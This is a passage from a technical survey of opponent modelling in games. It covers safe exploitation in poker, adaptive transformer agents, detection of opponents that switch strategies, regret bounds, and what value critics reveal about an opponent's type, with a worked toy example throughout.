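A restricted Nash response uses the same p in every situation, though the agent may have seen one situation thousands of times and another never. Johanson and Bowling showed that this can work badly with limited data. Their opponent was an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 millibets per hand within the simplified game. Their model assumed that the opponent would always call in situations it had never been in. With fewer than 100,000 recorded hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and reduced its winnings. Even a million hands were useless when the program had played them against itself, because they left out the situations it tended to avoid.

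In a data-biased response, the opponent has to follow the model with a probability that depends on n, the number of times the agent has seen it act in that situation. One version raises this probability in equal steps until n reaches 10. Another sets it to

P_max × n / (s + n)

where P_max is an upper limit and s controls how quickly trust grows. If n is zero, the opponent can do anything, so the agent prepares for the worst.

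In the running example, suppose P_max and s are both 1 and the agent has seen eight attacks and two holds. The opponent must follow the model with probability 10/11, so it attacks with probability at least 10/11 × 0.8, or about 0.73. Because this is more than half, the agent plays Counter. After a single attack, the guaranteed probability is only 0.5, and Counter has no advantage over the coin toss. With the ten-equal-step version, the agent is more cautious and prefers Counter only after six attacks in a row.

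The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. Johanson and Bowling prove that, with P_max at 1, the data-biased response gives the agent the best worst-case result across all Dirichlet priors whose starting counts add up to at most s in each situation. Southey and colleagues had to choose one prior, whereas this method protects the agent against a bad choice among many weak ones.

With the ten-step version, a model built from only 100 or 1,000 hands improved winnings very slightly and, as long as P_max was below 1, made the agent only marginally more exploitable. Self-play data also became useful. A version that gave full trust after one observation still fitted the model too closely, so the problem came from unreliable observed frequencies at small n as well as from the assumption about unseen situations.

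In these experiments, every recorded hand showed both players' cards, so the results don't cover hands where a fold keeps cards hidden. The program that supplied the data was also the opponent.

### What safe exploitation guarantees

Restricted Nash and data-biased responses limit how much an agent can lose, but they let it lose that much on every hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the stricter goal of exploiting mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that, to keep this guarantee in a repeated game, an agent departing from equilibrium can risk only what it has already gained, in expectation, from the opponent's mistakes.

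In the running example, the coin toss wins with probability 0.55 against attack and hold, but 0.57 against raid. A raid in the first round therefore gives the agent a surplus of 0.02. Guard's win probability can be as much as 0.15 below the guaranteed 0.55, so in the second round the agent can play Guard with probability 0.02 / 0.15, or about 0.13, and otherwise toss the coin. If the opponent keeps raiding, the surplus grows, and the agent can play Guard with probability 0.47 in the third round and in every round from the fourth on with probability 1.

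Against an Aggressor or a Turtle, the surplus stays at zero because neither ever raids. So a safe agent has to keep tossing the coin and lose nine percentage points per round, however certain it is of the opponent's type. That is a lot to give up if the agent has good evidence, but reasonable if the opponent may be pretending.

Jeary and Turrini note that safe methods have worked in small games with known equilibria but do not scale to games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, where programs can only approximate an equilibrium. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, *adaptation safety*, which requires only that the agent be no more exploitable than if it had not tried to exploit its opponent. The paper's search method, OX-Search, meets this standard even when the opponent model is inaccurate.

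### Learning when to be cautious

Neural systems have to strike the same balance without an exact calculation. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes GSCU, a system that learns embeddings of opponent policies before play, along with a single response policy that takes an embedding as input. During play, GSCU keeps a probability distribution over the embeddings. A bandit algorithm chooses between this greedy response and a fixed conservative policy by learning from the agent's own results which earns more reward. The tests used a predator-and-prey game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The poker opponents included policies from training, policies absent from it, mixtures of both, and opponents that adapted during play.

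The bandit should eventually stop the agent from relying on a bad model, but this may take a long time. In the running example, an agent that trusted its list of types won 47.5% of rounds against an opponent that alternated between attack and hold, compared with 55% for the coin toss. Using wins alone, the bandit would need about 340 rounds of each policy before a gap of that size was statistically significant at the 95% level.

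Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, built the compromise into training. StratFormer is a transformer that plays Leduc hold'em. Its input includes running rates of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. The network first learns to predict the opponent's actions while the agent plays an equilibrium policy. It then learns its own policy from the loss

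λ CE(equilibrium, π) + (1 − λ) CE(best response, π)

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when π gives high probability to the actions in the target. The weight λ depends on ε, the opponent's true exploitability in big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per hand:

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε / 0.40)

StratFormer trains on the best response alone against an opponent with ε of 0.40 or more, and gives the equilibrium target a weight λ of 0.35 against an equilibrium player. A data-biased response is more cautious when the agent has seen less of its opponent. StratFormer instead sets λ by how weak the opponent is. The training program has this information from the first hand of play, but the agent does not.

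Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer against six styles of opponent, each at two strengths, in three trials of 3,000 hands. On average it won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium policy did with the same cards. The gain was 0.821 against one extremely aggressive player, but averaged only 0.04 against the other eleven opponents. Going by the paper's confidence intervals, StratFormer did clearly better than the equilibrium policy against seven of the twelve opponents and clearly worse against two, though with only three trials these intervals are probably too narrow. Its largest shortfall relative to the equilibrium policy, 0.171, was against a moderate version of a player that calls too often. Caen and colleagues think StratFormer bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

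The test opponents were new only in a limited sense. Caen and colleagues made the 50 training and 12 test opponents by shifting the action probabilities of the same equilibrium policy, with different random seeds. The test opponents' strengths were also within the training range. The results are averages over 3,000 hands, so they show little about how well StratFormer plays in the first few dozen hands.

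Caen and colleagues present StratFormer's loss of only 0.05 per hand against the equilibrium policy as evidence of safety. This evidence is weak because the equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit its opponent. In the running example, Counter does as well as the coin toss against an opponent that attacks and holds equally often, even though Counter is exploitable. To establish safety, Caen and colleagues would need to compute a best response to StratFormer.

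### Learning to adapt from recorded games

Another approach is to train the agent on so many examples of adaptation that it can adapt to a new opponent without changing its weights. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* with a transformer called TAO, which preceded OMIS. TAO learns entirely from recorded games between known opponents and approximate best responses to them. One network learns to embed the opponent's play, with one loss for imitating the opponent and another for telling opponents apart. A second network learns to copy the best response given that embedding. During play, TAO keeps a window of recent games containing the opponent's observations, actions and rewards.

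Jing and colleagues prove that if TAO's network fits its training data perfectly, TAO is equivalent to a form of Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a training opponent from its current belief and plays the best response to it. This can be a poor choice early on, as with LIOM's random samples, because it doesn't account for how uncertain the agent still is. If the opponent is outside the training set, the belief settles on the training policy whose action probabilities are most similar to the opponent's, as in OMIS.

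The tests used a small soccer game and a game in which two cooperating agents try to hide a target from an opponent. In each, Jing and colleagues prepared eight opponent policies, trained on five and held back three. The opponent changed every 50 episodes over 2,500 episodes. The table gives average returns for one split of the policies, including results for three systems described earlier:

| System | Soccer, training opponents | Soccer, held-back opponents | Hidden target, training opponents | Hidden target, held-back opponents |
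|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 72.4 | 48.5 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 94.2 | 20.5 |

The held-back policies may have been easier to beat in soccer, so the fairest comparison is between systems in the same column. In the hidden-target game, TAO's lead was much larger against held-back opponents than against training opponents, and this was also true with a second split. The three held-back policies came from the same small pool as the five used in training, so this is a modest test of generalisation.

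### Generating more varied opponents

If agents do badly against unfamiliar opponents, the training set may be too narrow. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, generated training opponents that varied in both strength and style. Their framework, OEOM, trains six policies at a time against one another and regularly replaces the weakest with a copy of the strongest. At each step, policy k receives the reward

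α rₜ + β [log q(k | hₜ) − log q(k | hₜ₋₁)]

where rₜ is its ordinary reward, hₜ is its play so far, and q is a classifier that guesses which of the six policies produced that play. The second term rewards a policy for behaving in ways that make it easier to recognise, which pushes the six apart. After 25 rounds, OEOM has 150 policies. It ranks them by how they fare against approximate best responses and keeps 30 at even intervals, from weak to strong.

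Jing and colleagues trained DRON, LIAM, MeLIBA and a new transformer called IOM on these 30 opponents. For comparison, they trained the same systems on 30 handwritten opponents and on 30 from ordinary self-play. The games were predator and prey, foraging and cooperative cooking. The test opponents were policies outside the training set, at three levels of strength, and they changed every ten episodes. In the predator-and-prey and cooking games, most of the systems did best against the test opponents after training with OEOM. Removing either the reward for strength or the reward for style generally worsened the results. Enlarging the training set from 6 to 42 opponents usually helped, though some of the older systems got worse in the predator-and-prey game.

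The comparison also included an agent with no opponent model, which imitated the best responses without any record of how the opponent had played. Three older systems, DRON, LIAM and MeLIBA, beat it during training but often fell below it when the opponents were new. IOM, which takes as input a stretch of the opponent's play from the previous episode, outperformed it in both cases. The older systems probably did worse against new opponents because unfamiliar play produces embeddings their policies never learned to use, and these can mislead the policy in a way that the agent with no opponent model avoids.

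## Opponents that switch between modes of play

An agent that has identified its opponent correctly can still do badly if the opponent changes its policy. A switching opponent follows one fixed policy for a period, called a mode, then changes to another without warning. The agent has to detect that a mode has ended and stop relying on evidence from before the change.

### Sudden, gradual and reactive changes

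Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate opponents that change abruptly from those that change smoothly. A seller who suddenly starts accepting lower offers changes abruptly. An opponent that is itself a reinforcement learner often changes smoothly, because each update alters its policy only a little. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes the resulting problem as policy drift. When every agent keeps learning, the record of past play mixes data from many policies, possibly none of which are still in use.

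An opponent may also change in response to the agent, sometimes by a fixed rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the strategy Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's last move. Its policy stays fixed even though its actions vary, so an agent that includes the last round in its state can treat Tit-for-Tat as part of the environment. In principle the same is true of an opponent that learns by a fixed rule, but the state then has to include everything the opponent remembers.

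Deliberate reactions are more dangerous. In the running example, an opponent that worked out which policy the agent was using could hold against Counter and attack against Press. The agent would then win 40% of rounds, compared with 55% for the coin toss.

### Why a settled belief recovers slowly

Suppose the opponent in the running example plays as an Aggressor for 50 rounds, with 40 attacks and 10 holds. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that it is an Aggressor rather than a Turtle reach 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸ to 1. If it then becomes a Turtle, holds outnumber attacks by an average of 0.6 per round, so the odds take about another 50 rounds to return to even. During those rounds the agent keeps playing Counter and wins 46% of the time instead of 64%, which means about nine fewer wins. If the opponent becomes a Raider instead, the agent never identifies it, because the first attack reduced the Raider's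 probability to zero.

This kind of loss can continue for as long as the game lasts. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, prove this with a game in which the agent earns 1 if both players choose the first action, 0.5 if both choose the second, and neither player earns anything if their actions differ. The opponent alternates between long modes, playing only the first action in one and only the second in the next. An agent that assumes a fixed opponent comes to believe that the opponent plays each action about half the time, so the agent always chooses the first. It therefore earns nothing in half of the modes and gives up an average of 0.25 per round.

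One remedy is to allow for switches in the belief itself. Before each update, the agent moves a little probability to every type:

β̃(k) = (1 − h) β(k) + h / K

Here K is the number of types and h is the assumed chance that the opponent draws a new type at random in any round. With three types and h at 0.03, the agent starts each round giving every type a probability of at least 1%. Even after a long run of attacks, three holds in a row make the Turtle more likely than the Aggressor. But an Aggressor also holds three times in a row about once every 155 rounds, so the agent will sometimes abandon a correct belief.

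This update is part of the hidden-mode Markov decision process, a model in which the environment moves between a few modes that the agent cannot observe directly. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) argue in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* that such models are generally hard to solve and cannot add a new mode during play. Their own system, BPR+, identifies opponents from the agent's rewards and adds a small constant to keep every belief above zero.

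The agent can also forget old evidence gradually, by raising each belief to a power slightly below 1 before the update and then rescaling the beliefs to sum to one. With a power of 0.9, it relies mainly on roughly the last ten rounds, and a settled belief in the Aggressor returns to even odds after about seven rounds of Turtle play. Forgetting cannot restore the belief in the Raider once it has reached zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

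These remedies work only if the opponent's new policy is close to one on the list. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) therefore combines a belief about the current opponent with a shared library of behaviours that it revises slowly during play. Across twelve games, it lost less reward after switches than the other online methods tested, including a Bayesian method that allowed for switches.

### How quickly an agent can detect a switch

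Instead of adjusting its belief every round, an agent can keep its current model until it has strong evidence of a switch. Suppose it knows the old policy μ and the possible new policy μ′. Each action b then provides evidence of ln [μ′(b) / μ(b)]. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test, known as CUSUM, adds up this evidence and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It signals a switch when the total reaches ln A, where A is a threshold such as 100 to 1. After a real switch, the average evidence per action is

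D = Σ_b μ′(b) ln [μ′(b) / μ(b)]

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies. The expected delay is therefore roughly

ln A / D

For a switch from Aggressor to Turtle, D is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or 0.83 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A threshold of 100 to 1 requires 4.6 nats, which takes about six rounds. The running example is simple enough to compute the averages exactly, starting from a total of zero:

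| Threshold | Delay from the formula | Exact average delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2.8 rounds | 2.8 rounds | 30 rounds |
| 100 to 1 | 5.5 rounds | 6.1 rounds | 560 rounds |
| 1,000 to 1 | 8.3 rounds | 7.8 rounds | 2,265 rounds |

Waiting a few more rounds makes false alarms much rarer here, but only because Aggressors and Turtles behave so differently. Suppose instead that the opponent attacks with probability 0.55 and otherwise holds, and that this probability then drops to 0.45. The best response changes from Counter to Press, but D is only 0.02 nats, so a threshold of 100 to 1 takes about 230 rounds to reach. During that time the agent's chance of winning each round is only three percentage points lower, but this adds up to about seven lost wins, compared with about one for the switch from Aggressor to Turtle.

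A noisy signal also worsens the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) changed the reward rule of a cooperative task after 20,000 training episodes and tried to detect the change from the agents' returns. A statistical test on smoothed returns detected the change after 104 episodes on average, but had already raised 298 false alarms. Testing the variability of the smoothed returns took 251 episodes but raised only 11 false alarms beforehand. Without smoothing, the test detected the change in only one of three runs.

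The 104-episode delay is weak evidence that the detector responded to the change. It raised 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67, so alarms raised at random at that rate would have come sooner after the change. The slower detector's result is more convincing because, at its rate of false alarms, it would have taken well over a thousand episodes to find the change by chance.

### Detectors that do not know the new policy

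CUSUM requires the probabilities of actions under the new policy, which an agent seldom knows. MDP-CL, described in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016), learns its models from scratch. It first acts at random for w rounds and counts how the opponent responds in each situation, such as after each combination of the players' last moves. It turns these counts into a Markov decision process and computes the best policy for it. After every further w rounds, it builds another model from recent play and compares it with the first. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, MDP-CL discards both and explores at random again. A larger w makes the models more reliable but delays detection.

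*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which checks its predictions at every step instead of comparing whole models. DriftER predicts the next state, records whether the prediction was correct, and uses this record to compute a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. A wrong prediction raises the upper end of the interval, and a correct one lowers it. If the upper end rises n times in a row, DriftER registers a switch by the opponent and learns a new model.

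DriftER's guarantee assumes that the opponent does not switch while DriftER is learning, and that in any step the opponent explores or makes a mistake with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, DriftER detects a switch with probability 1 − δ if n is of the order of log δ / log ε. The formula follows from the chance of n mistakes in a row, which is at most εⁿ and equals δ when n = log δ / log ε. It therefore limits how often a particular run of n errors is a false alarm, but not how long detection takes.

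In the running example, an Aggressor departs from its usual action 20% of the time. Setting δ to 0.01 gives n = 3. DriftER would then take about five rounds to detect a switch to a Turtle and would raise a false alarm about every 155 rounds. It could miss a switch that made the opponent more predictable, because its prediction error rate would fall.

Everett (2017) introduced the Switching Agent Model (SAM) in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* to handle both gradual learning and sudden switches by the opponent. SAM keeps a running error for its current estimate of the opponent's policy and infers a switch when this error passes a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that SAM is tailored to deterministic actions and does not fully specify how the error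 decays or which response the agent should use next.

Their own system, OPS-DeMo, fills in these details for an agent that has a list of opponent policies and a trained response to each. Whenever the opponent plays action b in state s, OPS-DeMo updates the running error E of every policy μ on the list:

E ← E + [1 − μ(b | s)] − d

d = α Σ_b μ(b | s) [1 − μ(b | s)] + (1 − α) (n − 1) / n

The term in square brackets in the first line is large when μ made the action unlikely. The decay d stops ordinary randomness in the opponent's actions from building up in the error E. The decay is a weighted average of the expected error if the opponent follows μ and the expected error if it picks among its n actions at random. OPS-DeMo keeps E between zero and a threshold. When the error of the assumed policy reaches the threshold, the agent adopts the policy with the smallest error and halves that error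 so that it does not switch again too soon.

The strictness factor α controls the trade-off between delay and false alarms. With α at 0.8, the Aggressor model's running error falls by an average of 0.07 per round while the opponent is an Aggressor and rises by 0.29 per round after a switch to a Turtle. With α at 0.99, the error rises faster, by 0.36 per round, but falls by only 0.003 when the model is correct, so a chance run of holds can more easily cause a false alarm. Before the decay, an impossible action (a raid) adds 1 to the Aggressor's error, only slightly more than the 0.8 added by an unlikely one (a hold). OPS-DeMo therefore reacts to a raid more slowly than Bayes' rule does, but it never rules out a type permanently.

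Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10-by-10 grid where two predators had to catch two prey within 40 steps. The agent controlled one predator, and the other switched its target every 100 steps. OPS-DeMo earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for a single policy trained with the switches. OPS-DeMo's results were also much more consistent, because the single policy sometimes failed to catch both prey in time.

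This is limited evidence about competitive play. The other agent was a teammate with only two policies, and OPS-DeMo was given both in advance. The single policy received only the current state, with no record of the teammate's actions, so the test shows that tracking the teammate helped but not that OPS-DeMo tracks better than other detectors. Mridul and colleagues did not compare OPS-DeMo with SAM or BPR+.

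### Switches that leave no trace

In games with several states, D depends on the situations the agent visits. If the opponent's old and new policies are identical in all of those situations, D is zero and the agent cannot detect the switch at any threshold.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone earns 4 while the other gets nothing. Against Bully, a strategy that always defects, the agent learns to defect too. If the opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, it copies the agent's defections, so the agent sees no change, an effect known as shadowing. The agent keeps earning 1 per round when it could earn 3 by cooperating.

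To uncover such switches, the agent has to keep trying other actions after it has found a good policy, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call drift exploration. If the agent has not updated its estimate for an action in some situation for τ rounds, their R-max# algorithm assumes that the action earns the maximum possible reward, which gives the agent a reason to try it again.

Drift exploration can reduce an agent's reward. In a zero-sum game, departing from the best policy generally does so, and exploring may also provoke the opponent to switch. In a bargaining game where the seller changed strategy at round 100, R-max# averaged a reward of 2.16 with τ at 100, but only 1.10 with τ at 20 and 1.66 with τ at 160. The original R-max algorithm, which does not go back to old actions, averaged 1.79. R-max# did best when τ matched the time of the switch, which an agent would not normally know.

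### Why short modes defeat detection

Suppose the opponent in the running example alternates between Aggressor and Turtle in modes of m rounds, and the agent takes six rounds to detect each switch. It wins 46% of rounds before it adapts and 64% afterwards, so its average win rate is

0.64 − 0.18 × 6 / m

This is 0.63 with modes of 100 rounds, 0.55 with modes of 12 rounds (the same as the coin toss), and about 0.51 with modes of eight rounds. As m approaches six, the agent adopts each response just as the opponent abandons the policy it was meant for. Lowering the threshold to 10 to 1 reduces the delay to about three rounds, but the agent then raises a false alarm every 30 rounds on average.

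Short modes are even more of a problem for an agent that has to learn each response from scratch. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested MDP-CL in prisoner's dilemma matches of 1,000 rounds. The opponent moved at random between Tit-for-Tat, Bully and Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. The table gives average rewards per round, including those of a perfect agent that always knew the current strategy:

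| Chance of a switch per round | Perfect agent | MDP-CL | MDP-CL with drift exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.33 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| 0.015 | 2.32 | 1.79 | 1.99 |
| 0.020 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 1.94 |

The perfect agent's reward hardly changed, so the more frequent switches did not make the game itself less rewarding. MDP-CL used a window of 30 rounds, while at the highest rate the opponent switched about every 50 rounds, so much of each mode was over before MDP-CL had a usable model. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also used the best settings they found for each algorithm, so an agent that had to guess the window would probably do worse. WoLF-PHC, a learning algorithm intended for opponents that change slowly, averaged 1.63 at all three rates.

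If the switches follow a regular pattern, the agent may not need to detect them. An opponent that switches modes every ten rounds follows a single policy if the state includes the round number, so the agent can learn the schedule and prepare for each switch.

### Modelling how an opponent learns

Switch detectors suit an opponent whose policy stays fixed between switches, but an opponent that keeps learning changes its policy continually. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) argue in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* that continual learning is more realistic, since agents in a multi-agent game have an incentive to keep adapting. Their system, LeMOL, tries to predict how the opponent's policy will change.

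In LeMOL, one recurrent network condenses each finished episode into a summary. Another processes these summaries in order and maintains a vector representing the opponent's current stage of learning. During the next episode, LeMOL predicts the opponent's actions from this vector and what the agent has observed so far. Davies and colleagues trained the networks on records of several complete learning runs, using the log loss on the opponent's actions. LeMOL can therefore learn how an opponent's play usually changes next, whereas MBOM, described earlier, estimates this by simulating the opponent's reasoning.

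Davies and colleagues tested LeMOL in Keep-Away, a game in which a defender must block an attacker without knowing which of two landmarks the attacker needs to reach. The attacker learned throughout with MADDPG, a standard multi-agent algorithm. Over 15 runs, LeMOL's predictions were more accurate and stable than those of a version that did not model learning, and the better predictions improved the defender's play. A defender that trained with LeMOL but without access to the attacker's private information did about as well as an MADDPG defender that had this access. With an untrained opponent model, the same design was unstable and played poorly.

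The experiments covered one game and one learning algorithm for the attacker, so LeMOL may have learned how MADDPG attackers learn rather than how opponents learn in general. LeMOL also needs records of entire learning runs, which a real rival is unlikely to provide.

### A regret bound for rare switches

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove an upper bound on an agent's regret against an opponent that switches policies. Regret is the agent's shortfall in total reward compared with a player that knows every policy the opponent will use and when it will switch. Their algorithm, TSMG, divides the game into epochs and uses Thompson sampling to choose a policy at the start of each. It also measures how much the frequency of the opponent's actions in each state changed between the last two epochs. If the change is large enough, TSMG resets its belief to the prior.

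For a game of T rounds in which the opponent uses ℓ policies in turn, the expected regret is at most of the order of

ℓ + √(ℓ T log(T log T))

No algorithm can achieve regret much lower than √(ℓT) in the worst case. If the average mode lasts m rounds, then T = ℓm, and the regret per round is about 1/√m, apart from constants and logarithms. Making the modes four times as long therefore halves the regret per round. If the modes stay the same length as the game goes on, the regret per round does not shrink towards zero.

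The bound requires each mode to last long enough for the agent to detect the switch and learn the new policy. Successive policies must also differ enough for the agent to tell them apart by comparing epochs, and the game must keep returning to a particular starting state. The agent must know the rules and observe the opponent's actions, and its prior must cover the opponent's policies. The right detection threshold depends on properties of the game that the agent would have to estimate. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) removes some of this tuning with an algorithm that restarts its learning when the opponent may have changed and adapts to an unknown number of switches. It measures performance differently, using empirical Nash-value regret.

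The experiments with TSMG used much longer modes than the running example. Each game lasted 100,000 rounds with six modes, and each epoch lasted 2,500 rounds. In four games, TSMG had lower regret than both Thompson sampling without resets and a version that reset on a fixed schedule. In a grid game, its regret was less than half theirs. These games did not clearly meet the condition about returning to a starting state, so the method can work outside the theorem's assumptions.

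The regret bound assumes that the opponent's sequence of policies is fixed in advance, so it does not cover an opponent that adapts to the agent. It also does not count any reward the agent could have gained by influencing what the opponent did next. When DiGiovanni and Tewari had two copies of TSMG play each other, each copy could change its policy at every epoch, and regret grew in proportion to the length of the game in three of the four games.

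## Why a value estimate carries some information about the opponent

Most of the models and switch detectors described so far use the opponent's actions, which an agent often cannot see. The agent nearly always sees its own rewards, and many agents already have a critic that predicts them. Since true values depend on the opponent's policy, the critic's predictions and errors both contain some information about the opponent's type.

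### A critic with memory averages over types

Suppose the training program draws an opponent type at random before each match and keeps it fixed throughout. The critic receives the history h, which is everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far in the match. If training minimises the squared difference between the critic's output and the actual return, the best possible output is the average return that follows h. This average splits by type:

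V(h) = Σₖ P(k | h) Vₖ(h)

P(k | h) is the probability of type k given the history, and Vₖ(h) is the agent's expected return against type k from then on. An accurate critic's predictions must change as P(k | h) changes, so P(k | h) is an implied belief even though the critic never outputs it.

The formula is a special case of a theorem in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021). The theorem is that the value of a history is the average of its values under each possible hidden state, weighted by how likely each state is. An opponent's type is a part of the hidden state that stays the same throughout the match. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game of this kind. A drone with a camera chases another drone, which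 follows one of four scripted behaviours in each episode, such as hovering or flying in a circle. Louette and colleagues note that their construction does not directly apply if the chased drone has a memory or is still learning.

In the running example, let the value be the agent's probability of winning the next round, and suppose it always plays Counter and sees only whether it won. Counter wins with probability 0.64 against an Aggressor, 0.46 against a Turtle and 0.64 against a Raider, so three rounds might go as follows:

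| Results so far | Aggressor | Turtle | Raider | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.580 |
| Win | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.592 |
| Win, win | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.603 |
| Win, win, loss | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.590 |

The value here is always 0.64 − 0.18 P(Turtle | h). Someone who knew the win rates could calculate from a value of 0.590 that the chance of a Turtle is 28%, but could not tell how the other 72% divides between the Aggressor and the Raider. The values also depend on how often each type appeared in training. A critic trained mostly against Turtles would give lower values after the same results.

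Trained networks seem to learn implied beliefs, at least in small problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a hidden parameter, such as the bias of a coin. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of an agent that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers could also translate the Bayesian agent's running totals into the network's memory and back, but this is weaker evidence because an untrained network's memory often matched about as closely.

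Those networks were predictors and policies, not critics, and they had no opponents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives some evidence from games. It reports that agents trained against varied opponents worked out which one they were facing and reached a best response within the episode. Without varied opponents in training, agents have no incentive to learn to do this.

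### A critic without memory

A critic that receives only the current observation x learns the average of Vₖ(x) weighted by P(k | x), so it can reflect only what x reveals about the opponent's type. In the running example there is nothing to observe before a round, so the critic's output is always 0.58. In a larger game, the current position can indicate the type; for example, an opponent standing next to the agent's base is more likely to be aggressive.

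Baisero and Amato showed this limit in a navigation task where an agent has to visit a priest to learn which of two exits is heaven. At the fork between the exits, a critic given only the true state produced exactly the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, although a visit greatly improves the agent's prospects. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the same problem arises with several agents. The value of a state averages over all the histories that lead to it, so it discards information about what each agent still doesn't know.

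Louette and colleagues present their drone game as further evidence that a critic needs memory. A critic that received the true state, the current camera image and the agent's previous action failed to learn in either of two arenas. But a critic that received only the true state learned, and in the arena without obstacles it performed about as well as the best critic. A lack of memory cannot fully explain the failure, since the critic that failed received everything the state-only critic did and more.

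Every critic in the drone game also received a label for the evader's behaviour, as is common when training in a simulator. This makes the critics useless for identifying an opponent during play, because their input must already include that label.

### Errors when the opponent is not the expected type

A critic can also carry information about the opponent through its mistakes. Suppose its values are exactly right for type j, perhaps because the agent trained only against that type, and the real opponent is type k. Let qⱼ(s, b) be the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state when the opponent plays b:

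qⱼ(s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vⱼ(s′)]

Against type j, averaging qⱼ over the opponent's actions gives the critic's own prediction, so Vⱼ(s) = Σ_b μⱼ(b | s) qⱼ(s, b). Against type k, the average uses μₖ instead. The mean temporal-difference error is the difference between the two averages:

E[δ | s] = Σ_b [μₖ(b | s) − μⱼ(b | s)] qⱼ(s, b)

This derivation assumes that the agent still follows the policy π that the critic learned to evaluate, that it observes the state, and that the two players choose their actions independently given the state. If the opponent can react to the agent's move within the same step, its action probabilities depend on a as well as s. If part of the state is hidden, the average must also cover the possible hidden states, and the opponent's type can affect how likely each one is.

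If each round is a separate episode and a critic that is exact for Counter against an Aggressor instead faces a Turtle, its mean error is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.70 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = −0.18. But the error in one round is +0.36 for a win or −0.64 for a loss, so the agent needs about 30 rounds before the average error is typically two standard errors below zero.

The mean error can be large only if the two types behave differently and the difference matters to the agent. Its size is at most the total variation distance between μₖ and μⱼ multiplied by the range of qⱼ over the opponent's actions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves a similar bound for simulated driving, where a program generates adversarial trajectories. For the Aggressor and the Turtle, the distance is 0.6 and the range is 0.3, so the bound is 0.18, which equals the actual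 error. The Aggressor and the Raider have no actions in common, so their distance is 1 and the bound is 0.3, but the mean error is zero.

Over a whole episode, the discounted errors add up to the return minus the critic's first prediction. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023) proves that, for an agent with a fixed policy in two versions of an environment, the expected total of the errors equals the difference between the agent's values in the two versions. This difference is Vₖ − Vⱼ when the versions differ only in the opponent.

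An agent that keeps only the total error loses information about where the errors occurred. An opponent might attack more than expected in one part of the map and less in another, with opposite effects on the agent's reward. The errors could then cancel in the return, but averaging them separately for each part of the map would show both differences.

### No more information than the history

The opponent's type affects the history, and the critic computes its output from the history alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

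I(k; V(h)) ≤ I(k; h)

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same limit applies to temporal-difference errors, returns and anything else the agent calculates from the history. If an opponent model already receives the full history, adding a value estimate to its input gives it no new information about the type.

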